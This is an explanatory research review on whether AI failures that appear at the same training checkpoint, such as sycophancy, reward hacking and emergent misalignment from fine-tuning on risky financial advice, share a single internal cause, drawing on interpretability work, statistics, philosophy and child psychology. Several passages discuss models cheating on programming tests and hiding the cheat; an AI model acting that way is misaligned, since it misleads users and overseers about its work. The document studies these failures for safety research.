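In Pythia, accuracy on grammar tests rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level. The internal features that contributed to this accuracy kept changing. One feature responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 2% was at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. Early features tended to respond to particular word fragments and later ones to grammatical categories. In BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features shared between languages.

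These shares show when a feature matters to a task but not how much, since even a feature with a tiny effect can have all of that effect at one checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues therefore looked only at the features with the largest effects. They also approximated the effect of removing a feature, using a method that they say doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

#### Where crosscoders break down

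A crosscoder's memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which limits how finely it can date a change. With only three checkpoints, a feature that appears between 4 and 286 billion tokens has no useful date. Fixed thresholds on feature strength are also risky. He et al. note that a crosscoder can scale up a feature's strength by the same factor at every checkpoint without changing the fit, so only the shape of the strength curve is meaningful. It would be safer to date each feature by when it reaches a set share of its own peak strength.

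The method needs some adjustments for fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts it to narrow fine-tuning, including on risky financial advice, and mixes ordinary web text with the fine-tuning data.

The bigger problem for detecting co-emergence is that so many features appear early in training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that features in two small Pythia models emerge, disappear and reorganize about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. If the rate is constant within each period, about 29% of all changes fall in that first 1%. Two unrelated changes would then both fall there about 8% of the time, compared with 0.01% if changes were spread evenly over training. Seeing a failure and a new feature both appear at step 1,000 is therefore weak evidence that they are connected.

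### The geometry of representations

Some measures ignore individual features and ask how many directions a model's activations spread over. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, fed about 10,000 texts to each checkpoint and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token. They then found the share $p_i$ of the variance that lies along each principal direction and computed the effective rank:

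$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, and about 1.2 when one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each. A second measure is how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest.

In both OLMo 2 and Pythia, the effective rank went through three phases during pretraining. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold, and near the end of this phase Pythia's predictions most closely matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Finally it shrank, and Pythia's accuracy on trivia questions rose most during this phase. These phases were not visible in the loss, which fell almost steadily throughout.

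Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and their toy model suggests why the phases would be weak evidence about any particular failure. The toy model, a simple linear model trained with the usual loss, shrinks in the same way if some tokens are much more common than others and it has fewer internal dimensions than tokens to choose from. Nearly all language models meet both conditions. Two failures that begin during the shrinking phase could therefore be unrelated apart from their timing.

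A summary number such as effective rank can also miss the directions that matter. Pythia 1B answered 84% of a set of science questions correctly. It answered 85% correctly when Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions, but 23% when they kept only those ten. A failure that depends on one weak direction might hardly change the effective rank.

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) measured the number of dimensions around individual texts and found the largest change in Pythia between steps 512 and 8,000. These checkpoints are nearly 16 billion tokens apart, so the timing is only approximate.

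The effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model rose during SFT and DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning model solved more mathematics problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. A failure that begins when reinforcement learning starts will therefore coincide with the fall in effective rank, whether or not the two are related.

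### Gradient norms and turns in an adapter

Researchers who run their own fine-tuning can record signals that published checkpoints rarely allow. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient at each step, and it shows how strongly the current data pushes on the parameters. The other signal comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights $W$ and trains only a small addition, the adapter:

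$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. In the smallest version, of rank 1, each is a single vector, so researchers can follow its direction through training. If $v_t$ is the vector at step $t$, the turn at that step is

$$c_t = \cos\angle\,(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t).$$

A value of −1 means the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 means it has turned at a right angle, and +1 means it has reversed. Turner and colleagues had linked a spike in the gradient norm and a sudden turn in the vector to the start of emergent misalignment. If those signals were reliable, researchers could use them to date the internal change behind a failure to within a few training steps.

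In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others used the opposite order. Each phase lasted roughly 700 steps. One setup used a single rank-1 adapter, and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

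Rao and colleagues saved the adapters every five steps and measured their turns. At every 25th checkpoint, they also asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

Training on the risky advice produced emergent misalignment, but the gradient norm showed no clear spike when it emerged. The norm spiked at around step 200, which Rao and colleagues call spurious, and at the points where the data switched. It was also lower during training on safe answers. They suggest that harmful training may take larger updates because the model resists it. If this run used the original safe answers, which were much longer than the risky ones, their length could also explain the difference,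 because averaging the loss over more tokens can by itself lower the norm.

The adapter's direction was no better an indicator of misalignment. In the first phase, the rank-1 adapter turned sharply at around step 200, but the turn didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the direction swung back and forth instead of making a single sharp turn. The swings grew stronger with each phase and occurred whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues saw the same pattern with the larger adapters and concluded that turns may add little to what behavioural tests show.

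This evidence against the signal has two weaknesses. Rao and colleagues compared the turn in the single-adapter run with misalignment scores from the run with larger adapters, so the two curves came from different models. They also tested behaviour less often than they measured turns, so they could date the behavioural onset less precisely. Their result is a good reason not to substitute a turn for a behavioural test, but it doesn't rule out that turns coincide with misalignment in other models or datasets.

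#### The effect of answer length

The behavioural results also changed after Rao and colleagues noticed that their safe and risky answers differed in length. At first, the model had seemed to recover from misalignment after only about 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice had failed to bring the misalignment back. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

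*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer test prompts substantially shifted the measured rate of misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds emergent misalignment robust across new datasets, and none of this means that it is an illusion. But a change in answer length changes the activations and gradients, and it can also mislead AI judges. Researchers could then see two failure behaviours and an internal signal appear at the same time, even though the failures have no common origin.

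### A joint test of two failures

An internal change is evidence that two failures share an origin only if researchers can tie it to both. A feature that appears just as sycophancy and reward hacking begin is worth investigating, but researchers need to remove it and measure how each failure changes to test whether it contributes to both.

No study discussed here has run such a test on two failures, but the methods above cover most of what one would need. Researchers would first choose the prompts, the checkpoints and the rules for deciding when a failure begins. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), which tested whether two internal quantities develop together in Pythia, is an example of this step. Its list of checkpoints was final before anyone looked at the results on 2,000 held-out prompts. The paper describes its finding as an association because it didn't intervene on training.

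After finding when each failure began, the researchers would train one crosscoder on checkpoints from before, between and after the two onsets. The text should include examples of both failures and harmless examples of the same length. They would then remove each promising feature and measure both failures again, along with an ordinary ability such as following instructions. In the invented results below, three features appear at the same checkpoint, so timing alone can't show what each one affects.

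| | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 30% | 28% | 90% |
| Feature 1 removed | 11% | 9% | 89% |
| Feature 2 removed | 10% | 28% | 90% |
| Feature 3 removed | 8% | 7% | 35% |

Only feature 1 supports a common origin for sycophancy and reward hacking. Feature 2 contributes only to sycophancy, so it may have appeared at the same time as reward hacking by coincidence. Changing feature 3 affects both failures, but probably because the model can no longer follow the conversation, which suggests that both failures require that ability.

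The researchers should run the removals at the checkpoint where each failure begins as well as on the final model. When Ge and colleagues followed the grammar task through Pythia's training, different features had the largest effect at different times. A feature that supports both failures at the end of training may therefore not have helped start either.

Researchers could also change what the model learns. *Patterning* used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely connected with induction in the small two-layer model, then retrained it with different weights on those tokens. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed. With four times the normal weight, they formed earlier, and there were often three instead of one or two. If the same approach worked for failures, researchers could delay the feature they share and see whether both failures also appeared later.

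Hallucination and malicious answers might be a good first pair, since *Emergent Misalignment* found that hallucination rose first when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical data. A shared feature could have caused both only if it was present by the time hallucination began.

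## What a simultaneous onset can and cannot show

In the invented example at the start, sycophancy and cheating on programming tests both jumped at the same checkpoint. To conclude that one change inside the model produced both, a researcher has to accept four claims:

1. The failures are distinct, and they really did begin at the same point in training.
2. They probably wouldn't have begun together if they were unrelated.
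3. So something connects them. Either one led to the other, or something else caused both.
4. That something is a single change inside the model.

The first claim depends mostly on the tests and on the rule for dating an onset, since a badly chosen threshold can make separate onsets appear simultaneous. Two failures can also overlap by definition. If a user insists on the wrong year for a treaty and the model agrees, a sycophancy test and a hallucination test might both count that answer as a failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a similar example: if region A of a dartboard lies inside region B, every dart that hits A also hits B, and the overlap alone explains why. Researchers should check that few answers count towards both scores.

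### The chance that unrelated failures begin together

Suppose a series has 20 checkpoints and each failure is equally likely to appear first at any of them. Two unrelated failures then have a 1 in 20 chance of first appearing at the same checkpoint. If failures with a common origin always appeared together, a simultaneous onset would favour a common origin by 20 to 1. A researcher who had put the probability of a common origin at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should then raise it to about 69% (odds of 20 to 9).

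Here, a simultaneous onset can multiply the odds of a common origin by at most 20. If a common origin produced a simultaneous onset only 70% of the time, the factor would be 14. If the researcher also counted neighbouring checkpoints as a match, 14.5% of unrelated pairs would match, and the factor couldn't exceed 7.

The bigger problem is that onsets probably bunch together. Suppose 60% of them fall at the first checkpoint of SFT and the other 40% are spread evenly over the remaining 19. The chance that two unrelated failures coincide is then

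$$0.6^2 + 19\left(\frac{0.4}{19}\right)^2 \approx 0.37,$$

and the factor drops to at most 2.7.

This figure averages over two very different cases. Let $q_j$ be the probability that an onset falls at checkpoint $j$, and assume that a single change causing both failures would fall there with the same probability. Both onsets then fall at $j$ with probability $q_j$ if they have a common origin and $q_j^2$ if their origins are unrelated, so a common origin makes this outcome $1/q_j$ times as likely. This factor is 1.7 at the start of SFT and 47.5 at any other checkpoint.

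| Coincidence | Largest factor in favour of a common origin | Probability of a common origin, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets spread evenly, any checkpoint | 20 | 69% |
| 60% of onsets at the start of SFT, location ignored | 2.7 | 23% |
| The same, and both failures begin at the start of SFT | 1.7 | 16% |
| The same, and both begin together elsewhere | 47.5 | 84% |

The 60% figure is invented, and a real study would have to estimate it by recording when many behaviours, including harmless ones, first appear in the same run. Without such an estimate, it's hard to say how much evidence a simultaneous onset provides.

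Testing more failures also makes a chance match more likely. If four unrelated failures are each equally likely to begin at any of 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least two begin at the same one is 27%. With ten failures, it is 93%. A pair that researchers picked because it coincided is therefore much weaker evidence than a pair they named in advance.

All of these factors compare a common origin only with unrelated origins. If a change in training data would also have made both failures begin together, their simultaneous onset does not favour a common origin over the data change.

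### Reichenbach's principle of the common cause

The step from a coincidence to a connection has a long history in philosophy. In *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death, Hans Reichenbach proposed what philosophers now call the principle of the common cause. Suppose events $A$ and $B$ occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that $p(A \cap B) > p(A)\,p(B)$, and neither causes the other. Then, according to the principle, they have an earlier common cause $C$, and

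$$p(A \cap B \mid C) = p(A \mid C)\,p(B \mid C).$$

The same must hold when $C$ is absent. Once we know whether $C$ occurred, in other words, $A$ gives no further information about $B$.

Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that the food is bad on 10% of nights, and that each actor falls ill with probability 80% after bad food and 10% otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent.

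Now suppose that both are ill tonight. The probability that the food was bad is 88%, but they may have fallen ill separately. We can use the principle to infer a kind of cause from a correlation over many nights, but we can't use it to infer what happened on one particular night. A single training run is like one night. To show that two onsets are correlated, researchers would need several runs in which one failure tends to begin early whenever the other does. We can calculate the 88% only because we know how often each actor falls ill without bad food, and we mostly don't know the equivalent for AI failures.

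Even if SFT causes both sycophancy and hallucination, it may do so through separate changes inside the model, in which case fixing one won't fix the other. Sycophancy might still be a good warning sign for hallucination, as long as the developer keeps using the same training data.

### Connections other than a single internal change

The most obvious rival explanation is a scheduled change in training, such as new data or a falling learning rate, which could start several separate changes in the model at once. Repeating the run with different seeds can help, because the schedule stays the same. If the two onsets still move earlier or later together from seed to seed, the schedule alone can't explain why they move together.

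A shared prerequisite, such as fluency, makes the failures possible but doesn't produce them. It is harder to distinguish from a common origin because it is also a change inside the model. If many unrelated behaviours, including harmless ones, begin at about the same checkpoint as the two failures, that is a sign of a shared prerequisite.

The failures may also have begun before they were detected, if both tests first become usable at the same checkpoint. Child psychologists faced this problem fifty years ago. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had reported that several logical abilities emerge together at about age seven, but his tests relied heavily on children's verbal answers and explanations.

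Achenbach and Weisz (1975), in *A Longitudinal Study of Developmental Synchrony between Conceptual Identity, Seriation, and Transitivity*, used simpler tests to measure three abilities in 102 preschool children, twice, six months apart. To see whether a child understood that a thing's properties stay the same, the researchers watched for surprise when a trick changed the number, colour or length of objects. The children also put objects in order and worked out how two objects compared from their relation to others. The average scores, out of 3, were 2.10 for surprise at the tricks, 0.63 for ordering and 0.38 for inference.

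The three abilities emerged one after another. Achenbach and Weisz suggested that Piaget found that they emerged together because children acquire the verbal skills his tests required only after they have all three. This part of their argument is less certain because they had to extend their curves beyond the children they tested, but it is still a good reason to try a second, less demanding test before concluding that two failures share an onset.

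Finally, one failure may have led to the other between two checkpoints. Closer checkpoints would then show the same failure coming first each time, but a fixed order wouldn't prove that the first causes the second. Brainerd (1978) pointed out in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* that some sequences are guaranteed by what the tests measure. Children always learn to add before they learn to multiply, because multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition. Similarly, a model can't hide a cheat from its user without cheating, so if researchers score "cheats" and "cheats and hides it" as two failures, the second can never begin before the first, whatever happens inside the model.

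### Two scores that merely rise

Researchers sometimes correlate two scores across all the checkpoints instead of dating onsets. This method is much weaker than it looks. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, showed that quantities that vary over time can have high but meaningless correlations that are significant by the ordinary test.

In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner simulated pairs of unconnected random walks, each of which is a running total of random steps. After 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of the correlations ranged from −0.83 to 0.83. Correlations this large can arise by chance because each total carries over nearly all of its previous value, so the 10,000 points are far from independent. Checkpoints have the same problem, because each one inherits its parameters from the one before.

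Saving more checkpoints doesn't solve this problem. Ernst and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that, in regressions between series of this kind, the usual test statistics keep growing with the sample size, so a longer series can make a meaningless relationship look more significant. Correlating the individual steps instead of the totals does work for random walks. For checkpoints, this means comparing the changes in the two scores from one checkpoint to the next.

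#### Sea levels and bread prices

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2001) used a similar case against Reichenbach's principle in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices*. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen steadily, each for its own reasons. Bread therefore tends to be expensive in years when the sea is high, although neither causes the other and nobody would look for a common cause. Sober argued that attempts to rescue the principle fail, and that even a weaker version of it is mistaken.

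His illustrative figures cover eight years, in which the sea level rises from 22 to 31 and the price of bread from 4 to 20. Their correlation is 0.99, but the correlation between their yearly changes is only 0.47. That is easy to get by chance from seven pairs, and here it comes from a single coincidence. The sea level rises by 1 every year except one, when it rises by 3, and that is one of the three years in which the price of bread rises by 4 instead of 1. If the sea level's jump were equally likely to fall in any year, it would match one of the jumps in the price of bread 43% of the time. Using yearly changes therefore removes the trend but leaves the original question of how surprising a shared jump is.

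Philosophers disagree about what the example proves. One reply is that the principle applies to probabilities, and that frequencies from a drifting series don't estimate any fixed probability. Kevin Hoover defended the principle along these lines, distinguishing an association in a sample from a true correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this defence might rule out the standard examples in the principle's favour. The troupe's illnesses also form a series over time, since an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow.

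Daniel Steel accepted that the correlation is genuine and needs no common cause. He concluded that the principle fails in this case and shouldn't be applied to data with a trend. San Pedro (2010), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, considered whether the date could serve as the common cause. Both quantities are above average in all four later years, so the correlation disappears once we know which half of the period a year belongs to. But being late in a period doesn't cause anything, and San Pedro suggested that correlations of this kind are purely formal and need no causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems with the existing defences and recast the principle as a fallible guide to what we should believe.

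Whichever reply is right, almost any two things that gradually increase during training will correlate across checkpoints, and much of that correlation will arise because both are higher later in training. A correlation of 0.99 between sycophancy and reward hacking across a run would therefore, on its own, be almost no evidence of a common origin. A shared jump is better evidence, because a steady trend wouldn't produce it.

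### One origin, different onsets

Separate onsets don't rule out a shared cause either. Suppose an internal tendency to seek approval grows steadily from nothing to full strength over 100 billion tokens. The model starts giving in to users once the tendency reaches 20% of full strength, but it starts cheating on programming tests only at 70%, because the tendency has to outweigh a stronger habit of solving the problem. The two onsets are then 50 billion tokens apart, even though removing the tendency would remove both failures. A missing prerequisite can also delay a failure, since a model can't cheat at programming until it has learned to program, however strong the tendency is.

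This is a fair point, but it comes at a price. If a common origin often produces different onsets, then a coincidence is weaker evidence for one. Return to the 20 equally likely checkpoints, where 5% of unrelated pairs coincide:

| How often a common origin produces a coincidence | If the onsets coincide | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 20 to 1 for a common origin | Common origin ruled out |
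| 70% of the time | 14 to 1 for | About 3 to 1 against |
| 30% of the time | 6 to 1 for | About 1.4 to 1 against |

A researcher who claims the 20 to 1 from the top row when the onsets match can't then use the threshold argument to dismiss a mismatch. Researchers need to include the expected lag in the hypothesis before anyone looks at the scores. One falsifiable hypothesis is that sycophancy will begin first and reward hacking will follow within 50 billion tokens.

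### The same dispute in child psychology

Piaget faced this problem too. He held that children develop through broad stages, and that the abilities in each stage rest on shared mental structures. But he also reported that children understand by about age six or seven that rearranging objects doesn't change their number, by about eight that reshaping an object doesn't change its mass, and by about ten that reshaping it doesn't change its weight. He attributed such gaps partly to some materials being harder to reason about than others.

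Brainerd mainly objected that Piaget's stages described what children do without explaining it. A stage can explain behaviour only if it has a proposed cause that researchers can measure separately from the behaviour. Otherwise, saying that children pass a test because they have reached a stage only repeats that they pass it. Brainerd's example of a better stage theory came from research on salamander embryos, which had matched each new kind of movement to a separately measured change in the nervous system. The same objection applies to explaining two failures by saying that the model has entered a new developmental stage.

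Brainerd accepted that a sudden joint spurt would be evidence of shared causes. However, these causes could lie outside the child, as when language and arithmetic both improve quickly after children start school. The start of SFT could similarly make several failure behaviours emerge together. The studies Brainerd reviewed mostly found gradual change, with the abilities of a single stage emerging over many years.

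Later reviews found little of the expected synchrony. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, reported that most studies found only weak correlations between tasks from the same stage. They noted that Piaget had never claimed perfect synchrony, so the weak correlations didn't refute him outright. But they concluded that the evidence no longer supported a major shift between his two middle stages, and argued for describing development separately in each area, such as number or classification.

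Flavell (1982), in *On Cognitive Development*, argued more cautiously that many skills may develop independently, without a shared cause that makes them appear together. But he thought that a child's limited capacity to process information might keep some skills from getting too far ahead of others, and that development could turn out to be more stage-like than many of his colleagues believed. Such a general limit would act rather like a shared prerequisite.

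When Fischer and Bullock (1984) reviewed the field in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, many researchers had already given up the strong version of stages. Children's behaviour changed gradually, and at different rates in different areas. Fischer and Bullock thought a weaker version probably survived, with periods of unusually fast change across many areas but not all. They wanted researchers to test for such periods directly, for instance by looking for spurts on a continuous scale. Researchers were still interested in joint change, but they no longer took changes at the same age as proof of a shared structure.

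### What makes a coincidence more informative

Using narrower intervals strengthens the evidence most directly. If both onsets fall in the same interval out of 200 equally likely ones, rather than out of 20, the largest possible factor rises from 20 to 200. This only works if the tests can date each onset that precisely, and it doesn't rule out a cause that would have started both failures at the same moment.

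Where a shared onset falls in training matters as much as how precisely it is timed. An onset in the middle of a long phase, with the same data mix and a smoothly changing learning rate, is much stronger evidence of a link between the behaviours than one at the start of SFT. Researchers should list every change to the training run near the onset, even seemingly minor ones such as a new batch size or a restart after a crash. They should also check whether harmless behaviours changed at the same checkpoint.

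Finding that two failures occur on the same test items adds evidence that timing can't provide. Suppose researchers build a sycophancy test and a hallucination test around the same 200 topics, and the model fails each test on 60 of them. If the failures were independent, the model would fail both tests on about 18 topics, and more than about 24 would be unusual. An overlap of 45 would be a strong sign of a connection. Some of the overlap could come from topics the model knows little about, so researchers should compare topics of similar difficulty. Two separate changes that began at the same time would have no particular reason to affect the same topics, unless the new training data contained both flattery and confident errors about them. Researchers can check for this if the developer has published the data.

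## Repeat runs and interventions that separate common origin from shared timing

Narrow intervals and overlapping test items show what happened in one training run. Researchers can learn more by repeating the run with another seed, moving some of the data, or keeping the model from learning one of the failures. If one failure shifts or disappears and the other does too, something more than timing probably connects them. The table shows what each of the four causal arrangements predicts for two failures, A and B, with the weakest tests at the top.

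| Test | Common origin | A leads to B | Shared prerequisite | Shared timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run with new seeds | Onsets move together | B moves with A and never comes first | Onsets move together, as do those of harmless behaviours | Onsets move separately, or hardly move |
| Swap the later training between base models | Both failures follow the base model, or both follow the data | B appears only where A does | Either result | One can follow the base model and the other the data |
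| Delay the data behind A | B is late too, or A comes on time through B's data | B is late too | B keeps its date | B keeps its date |
| Move the suspected shared change | Both onsets follow | Both follow, if the change produces A | Both follow, as do harmless behaviours | At most one follows |
| Keep the model from learning A | B still appears, unless the shared change went too | B is late or missing | B still appears | B still appears |
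| Block an internal feature | Both weaken and other abilities survive | Blocking A's feature weakens both; blocking B's weakens only B | Both weaken, and so do other abilities | Only one weakens |

No single test separates all four arrangements. For example, keeping the model from learning A can reveal a causal chain, but it can't distinguish the other three arrangements, since B should still appear in each.

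### Repeat runs with other seeds

A new seed changes the model's starting parameters and often the order of its training text. If the onsets of two failures shift together across repeat runs with the same training schedule, the schedule cannot be the only link between them. The failures could still share a prerequisite or depend on the order of the text. For example, if the same batch of documents triggers both failures, both will start late in a run that reaches that batch late.

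The best public material is the set of extra Pythia runs introduced in *PolyPythias* (2025). *PolyPythias* found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. That stability limits what the runs can show here, because researchers can't correlate the onsets of two behaviours if those onsets hardly vary between seeds.

How much a behaviour varies seems to depend on how narrowly researchers define it. Michaelov and colleagues compared the probabilities that their 18 small models gave to words in ordinary sentences. From step 80 onwards, these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher across seeds and architectures. But the single abilities that Baherwani and colleagues tested appeared at widely different points in training across the ten Pythia runs of each size. Writing expected test results into a program is probably more like a single ability, so its onset may vary enough for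 this test.

Ten runs still give only a rough estimate. If the onsets of two behaviours have a correlation of 0.8 across ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.95. With five runs, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be significant. Some seeds may also learn everything faster. To allow for this, researchers can record when a set of harmless behaviours appears in each run and subtract their average shift from both onsets.

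The extra Pythia runs cover only pretraining, so researchers would have to repeat the post-training themselves to study sycophancy and reward hacking.

### Swapping the later training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked where language models get their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. They first fine-tuned models several times with different seeds to measure random variation in more than 30 biases. Then they swapped the instruction datasets between models, which they call cross-tuning. Seeds made some difference, but models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. They concluded that these biases are shaped mainly by pretraining.

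This matters for working out when a failure originated, because a bias can first appear after SFT even when pretraining created the conditions for it.

Cross-tuning could provide evidence against a common origin. If sycophancy followed the base model and reward hacking followed the fine-tuning data, a single change would be unlikely to have caused both. If both followed the base model, they could still come from separate parts of pretraining. Comparing training routes from one shared base has the same limit, because it can identify only the training phase in which a behaviour originated.

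### Moving the data

Researchers can narrow this down by changing when one kind of data appears within a training phase. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. The safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In some versions, a warning tag also marked harmful text. Three groups of models received this data from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and saw only text rated as safe until then. A fourth group saw only safe text throughout.

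With ordinary sampling, the base models that started receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely to complete harmful requests, and the models that saw only safe text were the most likely. But starting the safety data at 0% worked best with a sampling method that drops any continuation likely to trigger the warning tag. After further training on mathematics problems, starting it at 0% or 20% worked best under ordinary sampling.

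This experiment doesn't isolate timing, because a model that started on the safety mix at 0% of training used it for all 600 billion tokens, while one that started at 60% used it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues also tested only finished models, so they didn't find out whether any behaviour began when the safety data was introduced.

A version for co-emergence would keep the total amount of each kind of data fixed and change only the order. In the earlier example, an SFT dataset mixes flattering replies with confident answers to obscure questions. If researchers moved the flattering replies to the second half of SFT, sycophancy should emerge later and hallucination should emerge at the same point as before. If hallucination also emerged later, the flattering replies would be contributing to it as well as to sycophancy.

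### Moving an onset: the case of induction heads

The best-studied pair of simultaneous changes in language models is the emergence of induction heads and in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt without any change to its parameters. One measure of it is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. The other is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model solves a new problem when its prompt includes several worked examples of the same task.

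Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used the loss measure on 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the benefit of extra context rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. No change in the learning rate or weight decay was scheduled during that period. But Olsson and colleagues warned that they had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, and that a third change, such as the model learning to make its layers work together, could have produced both the induction heads and the greater benefit from context.

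They therefore tried to move the onset. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer, which records for each token what came before it. One-layer models have no earlier layer, and they develop neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could do both jobs. A head decides how much to attend to token $j$ by looking at a list of numbers called its key, $k_j$. In the new design, the key also includes the previous token's:

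$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier, along with their induction heads.

The fact that both changes moved together is much better evidence than the coincidence alone, because unrelated changes would not be expected to do so. But the new design gives every head information about the previous token, which other mechanisms could also use, so a shared prerequisite would also explain the result. In small models, removing the induction heads from the trained network also removed much of the in-context learning. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models.

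Later work has found other ways to influence when induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a minimal task, the time until a head emerges grows with the square of the context length. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits that interact to form the head.

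#### Later tests separate the two

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found the same coincidence with the other measure. In seven Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about step 1,000, when induction heads appeared. But when they disabled heads in 12 trained models, accuracy depended mostly on function vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task and emerged only around step 16,000. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving the strongest function vector heads active reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

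The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected the loss measure more than disabling function vector heads did, while few-shot accuracy showed the opposite pattern. Induction heads might still help function vector heads form, even if they are no longer needed in the finished model. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. Tests on a finished model can't settle this, because any such effect would have happened during training.

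Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened in training instead. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but excluded from one model's loss every token that it could have predicted by copying. If "the treaty of Utrecht" appeared twice in a text, they excluded "treaty of Utrecht" the second time. This removed 31.7% of the tokens.

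The model whose loss skipped certain tokens was much worse at copying. At step 5,000, it continued 13.3% of repeated random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control that skipped the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the drop, not the number. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had at some point scored above 80% on a test for induction heads, compared with one head in the model that skipped certain tokens.

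The researchers then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that copying can't solve, such as naming a country's capital. When none of the examples in the prompt contained the right answer, the model with less copying averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ability to solve these tasks appeared at about the same time in both models, which is the most important result for co-emergence. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem necessary for this ability to appear on time, although the model with less copying still copied a little.

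The sudden jump in the loss measure also disappeared when Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that a model could predict by copying. Much of the original coincidence therefore came from measuring copying twice, once inside the model and once in its predictions. Their main comparison used one seed, but two more seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, took the opposite approach and mixed short copying exercises into the training text. The exercises reliably made induction heads more active but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. Disabling the top 2% of induction heads still did more harm than disabling random ones. Heads that do both jobs, like those Yin and Steinhardt found, might explain this. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, offer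 another reason why copying and in-context learning can change separately. They found that models translate using heads that copy whole words by meaning, and that these heads work independently of the ones that copy single tokens.

#### A lag can depend on the training data

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a fixed order in the OLMo 2 checkpoints. Copying a repeated label came first, and matching examples by their category came last. But such an order can change with the training data.

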